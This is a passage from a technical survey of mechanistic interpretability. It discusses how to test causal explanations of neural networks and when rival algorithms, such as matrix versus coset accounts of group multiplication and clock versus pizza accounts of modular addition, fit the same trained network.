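If an exchange changes the answer, the exchanged part of the network can control the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers often then call that part "the mechanism", which suggests that the network needs it and has no alternative. They recommend following Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who advise running the experiment in both directions, by restoring the part's activations in a run that lacks the behaviour and disrupting them in a run that has it.

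The four-neuron XOR network shows why it is useful to test both whether a circuit is enough to produce an answer and whether the network needs it. If we insert the sum circuit's activations from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0), the output rises to 0.5. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the answer becomes yes, which shows that the sum circuit is enough to produce a yes. If we disrupt the circuit in a run on (1, 0) by inserting its activations from (0, 0), the output is again 0.5 and the answer is still yes, so the network can do without it. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reverses both results, making the sum circuit necessary but no longer enough.

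Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, about what would have happened on the same input without the part, and consider such claims very hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the part removed, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. The difficulty is deciding what to replace the part with and what to hold fixed. Different choices can give different results, as they did for the neurons in Qwen3-0.6B.

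Removing a direction can give false support to an explanation. In the three-neuron network, the input 1 produces the hidden state (1, 0, 1). Removing the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to $2\times(-0.5)+1=0$. The same thing happens for every input, so the diagonal looks indispensable, even though the output is correct when both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are set to 0. Removing the diagonal alone pushes $h_2$ to a value it never normally has, which is the same problem that made the original exchange misleading.

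A backup elsewhere in the network can cause the opposite mistake, so the removal experiment on Llama's supposed carry variable was not conclusive. Removal also cannot separate algorithms that use the same neurons, such as Alice's and Bob's, because it damages both equally.

### Matching each step

The tests so far compare what the network and the algorithm do after an intervention. Lorenz and Tull propose also comparing how they are built. In what they call a mechanism-level abstraction, the rule for each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a specific piece of the network. That piece must compute the variable from the parts of the network that represent the other variables in the rule.

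For deterministic models such as neural networks, they prove that this amounts to constructive abstraction plus a condition on the network's wiring. Every path into a variable's part of the network, whether from another variable's part or from the network's inputs, must pass through the part for one of that variable's parents. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality satisfies this condition. Its neurons for $B_1$ receive signals only from the first two items, and signals reach the output only through the neurons for $B_1$ or $B_2$.

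They also give a small example that passes the intervention test but fails this one. A variable $Y$ has no parents in the high-level model, whereas a path in the low-level model leads from $X$ into the pair of variables that represents $Y$. No piece of the low-level model computes $Y$ without $X$, even though all the interventions match.

Whether this test solves the LessWrong puzzle depends on how we group the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$. If they are separate parts, the wrong explanation fails, because $X_3$ gets its value from $X_1$ by a path that avoids $X_2$. If they together form the part for $Y_1$, and we read the value of $Y_1$ from $X_2$, the wrong explanation passes. The path then starts inside the right part, and copying $X_2$ gives the same result as copying $X_1$ on the only two input settings allowed.

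The condition may be too strict for trained networks. In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every neuron, so the neurons for $B_1$ would have direct connections from the third and fourth items. The explanation would fail the condition even if those connections were tiny or cancelled out. A practical version would need a rule for ignoring weak connections. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often useful abstractions meet the condition.

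It also doesn't distinguish Alice from Bob. Once we replace the neurons with either student's coordinates, each of that student's two quantities depends only on $a$ and $b$, and the output depends only on those two quantities. Every step of either student's algorithm then has its own piece of the network.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation that correctly describes what a network does should also be useful on inputs that weren't used to find it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took algorithms that earlier work had proposed for five tasks and used DAS to locate each algorithm's variables on familiar prompts. They then tried to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

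Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows in the task of identifying the right name:

1. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activations that should hold the position of the right name.
2. Insert them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Work out which name the algorithm predicts for each of these runs, and score the new prompt by how well the model's outputs agree.

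If the model computed the variable properly on the new prompt, activations transplanted from that prompt should work in the other prompts too. A low score suggests that the model did not use its usual procedure and may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows four of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt.

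| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probes (best version) | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price questions in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names written in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Reworded test of whether the model obeys an order to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

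Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its AUC also changed less as prompts became more unusual. In one task, the model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples. When both examples were from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. When both were from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

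These results are good evidence that the located variables have something to do with how the model succeeds. Huang and colleagues found that AUC generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but that the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but still predicted the model's behaviour poorly on unfamiliar prompts. When two representations of a variable have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts the model's behaviour better.

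That rule chooses between locations, but a location it rejects may still represent a step of the algorithm. The authors think the early representations poorly predict whether the model's final answer is right because the model computes them easily either way.

The experiment also didn't compare rival algorithms, since each task had only one, but one observation suggests how such a comparison might go. For the price questions, the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. The researchers noticed that Llama might be taking a shortcut, answering no as soon as the first check fails. The shortcut gives the same answers as the full algorithm, so only evidence about the intermediate steps could reveal it.

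New inputs are most useful for separating algorithms that compute different functions, such as the two algorithms for hierarchical equality that compare different pairs. The And-Or and And-Or-And algorithms compute the same function, so new inputs alone cannot separate them if the network always answers correctly. A researcher would have to run interventions on the new inputs or study any errors the network makes.

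### What counts as an intervention

All these tests assume that the researcher has changed the intended variable and nothing else. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) examine how that assumption can fail. They imagine a conversation between Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities, $A$ and $B$, and Sofia, who is sure that $A$ causes $B$. She tells him to set $B$ to 5 and predicts that the distribution of $A$ won't change.

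Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5, but $A$ changes too. Sofia says he must have intervened on both. He keeps trying until $B$ is 5 and $A$ is unchanged, and she says her theory has passed. Her theory could not have failed, because she accepted an action as the right intervention only if it produced the result she expected.

To make the problem precise, Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions in the world from interventions in a model, and call the rule that connects them an interpretation. They consider four reasonable requirements for this rule:

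- An action that has exactly the effects of some intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the data. Under that rule, every causal model that fits the data from before any intervention also passes every experiment. To make a model falsifiable, researchers have to give up at least one of the requirements. For example, they can insist that every action changes a single variable, or count only the simplest action that produces a given change.

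Such restrictions can rule out variables that seem natural. In one of their examples, a heart disease score averages twice the level of "bad" cholesterol (LDL) minus the level of "good" cholesterol (HDL). Raising LDL by 1 unit raises the score by 2, while raising HDL by 1 unit lowers it by 1. Both changes raise total cholesterol by 1, so raising total cholesterol by 1 has no definite effect on the score. $B_1$ has the same problem in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, where setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 3 can give a different answer from setting both to 0.

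Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception to the general problem because it is clear what setting a neuron's activation means. But what it means to set a variable of an algorithm depends on an alignment map. DAS chooses this map so that interventions give the predicted answers, and someone who keeps making the map more flexible until they do is in much the same position as Sofia. Fixing the map and the limits on its flexibility before testing it on new interventions can solve this problem, because the prediction can then fail, as it did for rotations and the carry variable in Llama.

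### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state what their conclusions depend on. Joshi and colleagues base their proposal on Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy, which covers, from lowest to highest, what occurs together, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues want each paper to specify the quantity it estimates, the interventions it allows, and the explanations its evidence can't tell apart.

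A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, and the authors acknowledge that researchers in the field may use some of these verbs only out of habit.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call for researchers to provide a numbered list of identification assumptions, the conditions under which their evidence would support the causal claim. Researchers would have to test or stress at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For DAS, Lin and Liu list two assumptions that a high IIA does not test. The correspondence between the network and the algorithm must hold under intervention, and the search must have found a genuine alignment, not an artefact of optimisation.

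They support the proposal with two audits. In the main audit, one coder examined ten papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random, and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. In the other audit, two coders judged 30 papers and also found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one, so the audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point. These two coders also often disagreed. Depending on how their disagreements are resolved, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of a stated assumption.

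Listing assumptions helps researchers choose which experiment to run next. Someone who has to write "no other circuit contributes to this answer" has a reason to randomise the rest of the network. Having to write "these two properties can vary separately" is likewise a reason to look for inputs where they do. The list doesn't exclude any algorithm by itself, and Lin and Liu accept that it could become a formality.

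| Test | A rival it can exclude | A rival it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Change several variables at once | "At least two of four" in a network that needs three | Alice's or Bob's algorithm |
| Randomise everything the explanation omits | The sum circuit as the whole explanation of the four-neuron XOR network | Alice's or Bob's algorithm |
| Remove a part | A claim that the four-neuron XOR network needs its sum circuit | A false direction whose removal disturbs a dormant neuron |
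| Match each step to a piece of the network | The chain that starts from $X_2$, if the two inputs are separate parts | The same chain, if the two inputs form one part |
| Predict answers to new inputs | An algorithm that compares the wrong pairs of items | And-Or in a network that uses And-Or-And |

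## Have rival algorithms been reported for the same trained network?

Most of the rival explanations so far came from exhaustive searches or from examples built to make a point. Researchers have also produced rivals unintentionally, by publishing different algorithms for the same kind of network. The clearest case is small networks trained to combine the elements of a group.

### Two algorithms for combining permutations

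A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another. One element changes nothing, and every element can be undone. The six ways of rearranging three items, called permutations, form a group. Reversing 123 gives 321, and swapping the first two items then gives 231. Doing the swap first gives 312, so the order matters. The disputed networks mostly handled permutations of five items, of which there are 120. Each network received two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and had to output their combination $ab$.

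Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group gives each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for $ab$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, multiply the result by $\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and add up the diagonal. The total is largest when $c=ab$.

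For three items, $\rho(a)$ can be a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $a$ moves item $i$ to position $j$. The total in the last step is then the number of positions where the candidate matches the right answer. If the right answer is 231, that candidate scores 3, while 213, 132 and 321 score 1, and 123 and 312 score 0.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and it divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, the permutations that leave item 3 in third place, 123 and 213, form a subgroup. Its three cosets group the permutations by the position of item 3. Doing the same for the other two items gives nine blocks, one for each item in each position. A network that computes which blocks contain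 $ab$ can score each candidate by how many of those blocks also contain the candidate. For 231, this gives exactly the same scores as the matrices.

The two accounts differ in how the network finds $ab$. According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron checks for one block. The first permutation moves item $i$ to an intermediate place, and the second fills position $j$ from an intermediate place. If the two places are the same, $ab$ puts item $i$ in position $j$. Each place has a number, and the neuron subtracts one place's number from the other's, so a match gives 0. In their five-item example, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The matrix algorithm would instead multiply entries of the two grids and add up the products.

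### Why the same evidence suited both

Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence from a network with 128 hidden neurons. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores and nearly all of its input weights. They could recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly by combining activations. Removing the main representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the parts they considered noise did not raise the loss.

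Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six, and compared each neuron with every subgroup. The input to most neurons was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

The three-item grid shows how both sets of results can be correct. An entry of the grid is 1 exactly when the permutation belongs to the corresponding coset, so any weighted sum of matrix entries is also a weighted sum of coset memberships. The main representation in the five-item network is the five-by-five grid with a constant part removed. Removing the directions that carry its matrices therefore removes the information about those cosets too, so the network would fail whichever account is correct.

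Stander and colleagues argued that cosets explained more than the matrix algorithm did. The matrix algorithm doesn't predict that neurons should be constant on cosets, and they found no sign of matrices in the weights, apart from a one-number representation that separates even from odd permutations. In one intervention, replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the networks more confident in their correct answers, which they said the matrix algorithm doesn't predict.

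In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing just 0, so a network can't solve the task with cosets.

| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
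|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has a similar effect on both kinds of network, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss in both. Wu and colleagues explain the lower loss by writing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $(x+|x|)/2$. The $x/2$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so using $|x|$ roughly doubles the useful signal. The table shows that these interventions were poor at distinguishing the algorithms. Other interventions might do better, since none of these was an interchange intervention on a step where the two accounts disagree.

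### A guarantee computed from an explanation

Wu and colleagues then looked more closely at the weights and found a structure that includes both earlier findings. In the main representation for five items, each matrix only shuffles a fixed set of five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's input from each permutation depends only on where the matrix sends one of these vectors, so it can take only five values, one per coset. The team proved that any function that is both built from one representation's matrix entries and constant on cosets must have this form. All the networks they examined had both properties, so the two earlier papers had each correctly described part of what individual neurons do.

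Neither paper had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the three-item example, suppose there is one neuron for each item and position. Each neuron fires when its sum is positive, lowering the score of every candidate that puts that item in that position. The right answer never loses points, because the intermediate places match for each of its item-position pairs, making the neuron's sum 0. For a wrong candidate, the sums for its three pairs add up to 0 but aren't all 0, so at least one is positive and the candidate loses points. The argument works only if every neuron uses the same numbers for the places and no neuron is missing.

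This account also explained a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members in the more common representation, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, compared with ten members and 100 neurons in the other.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network:

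1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network from the real one.
2. Work out by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to every other answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program measures how far the idealised network is from the real one. A good explanation should also save time. If the new account is right, the idealised network behaves the same way on every input, so one run is enough to check which answer it scores highest.

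They tried this on 100 networks trained on five items. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy, essentially 100%. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with guarantees near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, they found that the explanation didn't hold for 45 networks, because the neurons used inconsistent numbers or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

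The 0% guarantee for cosets doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description into a program, and their program may be too pessimistic. A high guarantee is stronger evidence because it shows that the idealised network is close enough to the real one to account for its accuracy. But it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since another description of the same idealised network would have the same guarantee.

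### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues claimed that different networks learn different algorithms for addition modulo a number. Each network could still have just one correct explanation, so this would not be a failure of identifiability. The group dispute, by contrast, was about two explanations of the same kind of network.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. To compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, the clock algorithm adds the angles, 240° and 180°. The total, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each number as horizontal and vertical coordinates, so to add two angles $x$ and $y$ it has to multiply their coordinates, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.

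The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, inside the circle. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at 30° and 210°, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. It can do this using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. But the closer the midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the signal. With $w=2\pi/12$, the score for answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ in the clock algorithm and

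$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

in the pizza algorithm.

| Sum | Midpoint: direction and distance from centre | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 210°, 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 30°, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | at the centre, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm can't compute 10 + 4 with this circle, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

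Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in either input, and should be near 100% for the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance is low if the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. A network with constant attention, which couldn't easily multiply its inputs, had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. A network with ordinary attention had 33.36% and 0.85. When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

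As the strength of attention gradually increased from one design to the other, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some fell in between, perhaps because they used clock on some circles and pizza on others. Such a network would run two algorithms at once, like the four-neuron XOR network.

### The case for one procedure

Two papers from 2025 challenge this division. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number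 the cosets share.

A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a neuron can respond to a group of answers close together on its circle, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Each circle orders the answers differently, so the groups from several circles have only one answer in common. The number of circles that networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. McCracken and colleagues compare this to one search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures, so they allow clock and pizza circuits to differ in detail.

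Approximate cosets also complicate Wu and colleagues' control experiment. Networks that add modulo 53 can't use exact cosets, but if they use approximate ones, their similar responses to the interventions may partly reflect a similar mechanism.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit doesn't occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If attention had added the angles, these inputs should form a closed loop for each circle, with all pairs of numbers that have the same sum at the same point. In both networks the inputs instead formed a filled disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in both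 networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers being added were close together, which had been considered a mark of the pizza algorithm.

The paper also proves that the clock's loop can't arise under certain conditions. The main condition is that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave that depends on $a$ and a wave that depends on $b$. This condition already excludes the multiplication that the clock needs, so the argument rests mostly on the evidence that trained neurons have this form.

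The discs are strong evidence that the supposed clock network doesn't add angles before its first layer of neurons. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain. Networks that share an early representation but differ later may or may not count as running the same algorithm, depending on the standard for sameness.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

A network could also match one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to look for intermediate results. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, algorithms that first add two of the numbers fitted partly. The one that starts with the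 first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right.

A partial fit is hard to interpret because an algorithm that passes 70% of interchange interventions could be mostly right or completely misleading. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every exchange succeeded, but a single failure between two inputs kept them out of the same set. Pîslar and colleagues relax this requirement and assign different inputs to different algorithms. They choose a minimum accuracy, find the algorithm that reaches it on the most inputs, set those inputs aside and repeat. They assign the remaining inputs to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step, which doesn't explain how the network reaches it.

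This creates a trade-off between accuracy and the share of inputs that get a real explanation, because the trivial model is always perfectly accurate but explains nothing. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At an IIA of 1, no single model explained more than about half of the inputs, whereas one combination explained 75% and another 88%. At a required IIA of 0.8, single models and combinations all covered every input. Combinations also covered more of the addition problems than single models did when the required accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.

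These gains come partly from added flexibility. The method assigns inputs to groups after seeing which exchanges succeed, and each group's accuracy counts only exchanges between its own members. With two groups of equal size, that leaves out half of all exchanges. The assignment would be better evidence if a simple property of the inputs, such as the size of the first number, predicted the groups of new inputs.

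The combinations also don't necessarily mean that GPT-2 switches between algorithms. Some combine a model that keeps two numbers separate with one that has already added them. These could be two stages of the same procedure, with GPT-2 reaching each stage at different layers for different inputs. In the logic task, the 88% combination uses a variable from a procedure that first rewrites the expression, here as "X or not Y", while the 75% combination uses one from a procedure that evaluates the expression as written. At least 63% of the inputs must belong to both combinations, so each of those inputs has two descriptions that pass perfectly.

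The exhaustive searches on XOR could count such descriptions but couldn't show whether two of them were parts of a third. Wu and colleagues analysed the weights of the permutation networks and found that two descriptions were parts of a third, and their guarantees supported this fuller account in about half of the networks. For modular addition, the strongest evidence against separate algorithms came from the shape of the activations. Pîslar and colleagues used only interventions, which don't show whether GPT-2 uses several procedures or is partway through one.

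## When do two descriptions name the same algorithm?

To count the explanations that fit a network, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. Without one, every rewording counts as a new explanation, but a rule that is too loose counts algorithms that work differently as one.

Some differences between descriptions clearly don't change the algorithm. In the algorithm for hierarchical equality, we could let $B_1$ be 1 when the first two items differ instead of when they match, and do the same for $B_2$. The last step would still check whether the two values are equal, and every intervention would have the same effect once we translated the values. The order of the two comparisons doesn't matter either, because neither variable depends on the other.

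A difference in the level of detail is also harmless. The left-equality algorithm, for example, differs from the algorithm with both equalities only by leaving out $B_2$. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proves that if one algorithm is an abstraction of a network, and a second is an abstraction of the first, then the second is also an abstraction of the network. So the left-equality algorithm fits wherever the algorithm with both equalities does, and counting both would count one process twice.

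Two algorithms really conflict when they are equally detailed but their intermediate variables carry different information. Alice's and Bob's algorithms for XOR are an example.

| Input $(a,b)$ | Alice: "$a$ but not $b$", "$b$ but not $a$" | Bob: "not both", "at least one" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice's values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and Bob's are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither student's values can be worked out from the other's, so no renaming turns one algorithm into the other.

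### Two circuits that translate into each other

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a less clear case. Their first circuit is the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality, with the variables $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$. The second circuit stores the first equality as $D_1$, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and stores it as $D_2$, which $C$ then copies.

The states of the two circuits correspond one-to-one. With square brackets standing for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the translation is

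$$B_1=D_1,\qquad B_2=[D_1=D_2],$$

and to go back we use $D_2=[B_1=B_2]$. Each circuit's state therefore contains everything in the other's, unlike Alice's and Bob's.

Interventions are harder to translate. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so both circuits output no. If we set $B_1$ to 0 in the first circuit, both pairs count as different and the output becomes yes. Setting $D_1$ to 0 in the second circuit doesn't change the output, because $D_2$ is computed directly from the inputs. To get the same effect, we also have to replace the rule that computes $D_2$.

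| Intervention on the first circuit | $D_1$ in the second circuit | $D_2$ in the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $[A_1=A_2]$ | Compares the two equalities |
| Set $B_1$ to 0 | 0 | $[A_3\neq A_4]$ |
| Set $B_1$ to 1 | 1 | $[A_3=A_4]$ |
| Set $B_2$ to 0 | $[A_1=A_2]$ | $[A_1\neq A_2]$ |
| Set $B_2$ to 1 | $[A_1=A_2]$ | $[A_1=A_2]$ |
| Set $B_1$ to 0 and $B_2$ to 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper evidently mislabels the replacements for setting $B_1$ to 1 as those for setting it to 0.) The replacement also depends on earlier interventions. Setting $B_1$ to 0 normally makes $D_2$ depend on the last two items, but if we have already fixed $B_2$, it makes $D_2$ a constant.

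Whether the two circuits run the same algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and Geiger and colleagues don't settle which ones to allow. They worry that the operations a translation requires may be unnatural or too complex. But they also see a sense in which the second circuit represents whether the first two items are the same in the way the first circuit does, through an operation on the circuit rather than through any particular set of its states.

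The same choice affects experiments. Suppose $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two neurons in one layer of a network that answers yes when $D_2$ is above ½. A nonlinear alignment map can convert them to $B_1$ and $B_2$. If we transfer $B_1$ from a source, the inverse map sets $D_2$ to $[B_1=B_2]$, and the network gives the predicted answer every time. The algorithm with both equalities therefore has an IIA of 1, even though the inverse map does the comparison and the network only copies the result.

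No linear map can do this. When $D_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $B_2$ stays fixed, $D_2$ has to rise if it was 0 and fall if it was 1, but a linear map would change it by the same amount in both cases. The two circuits are interchangeable if any map is allowed, but not if the map must be linear.

### Which changes of coordinates are safe?

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies exactly which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction. It considers representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Some learning methods can recover the blocks but not the coordinates inside them, so two trained models may encode the same concept in different ways. The same intervention on a block might therefore mean different things in the two models.

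Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The network and the algorithm are both deterministic.
- The coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables.
- The algorithm is an exact constructive abstraction of the network, so each variable's value depends only on its own block.
- Interventions set whole blocks to fixed values.

Let $T$ be any invertible change of coordinates. The theorem states that $T$ preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if

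$$T=\sigma\circ D,$$

where $D$ re-expresses each block separately and $\sigma$ rearranges the coordinates. The rearrangement can move a coordinate only to a position that allows the same values, and each variable has to follow its block to the new positions.

In the most detailed abstraction, each variable is the complete content of its block. If this abstraction still holds after applying $T$, one new block must be enough to recover all of the old block, so $T$ can't mix in content from other blocks.

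The simplest change of coordinates that the theorem excludes is $T(x_1,x_2)=(x_1\oplus x_2,\;x_2)$, where each coordinate is its own block. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the old coordinates means copying the second new coordinate into the first. This no longer sets a variable to a fixed value, because the copied value depends on the input. The translation between the two circuits for hierarchical equality mixes $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the same way, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Converting between Alice's and Bob's coordinates also mixes blocks, because Bob's "at least one" is the sum of Alice's two quantities and $k_3$.

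A change outside the protected class must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave others intact. For example, an algorithm might have the variables $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_3\oplus x_4$, computed from the blocks $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3,x_4\}$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1\oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2\oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks, but $x_3$ cancels out of the first variable, so the abstraction still holds. The theorem can therefore show that a change of coordinates is harmless, but mixed blocks alone don't prove that two descriptions name different algorithms.

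Zaghw and colleagues also prove that two abstractions are the same except for the names of their values if they use the same blocks and group each block's states in the same way.

The researchers illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others on synthetic data with two known concepts. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers then changed one concept in the reference model and carried the change over to the others, block by block. The error relative to the variation in the data was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction in those models. The method needed examples labelled with the concepts' values, and the theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so neither helps researchers find the right algorithm.

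### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Sun and Toneva define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, Alice's and Bob's algorithms are not equivalent, even though one network implements both. The difference circuit stores exactly Alice's two quantities in its hidden layer. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both leave that layer at 0, so no alignment map can recover Bob's variables there.

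The definition also allows researchers to ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without knowing what it is. Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their method, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. The variant should still run the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the second network's. If so, add 1 to a running total $s$.
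3. Do the same starting from the second network.
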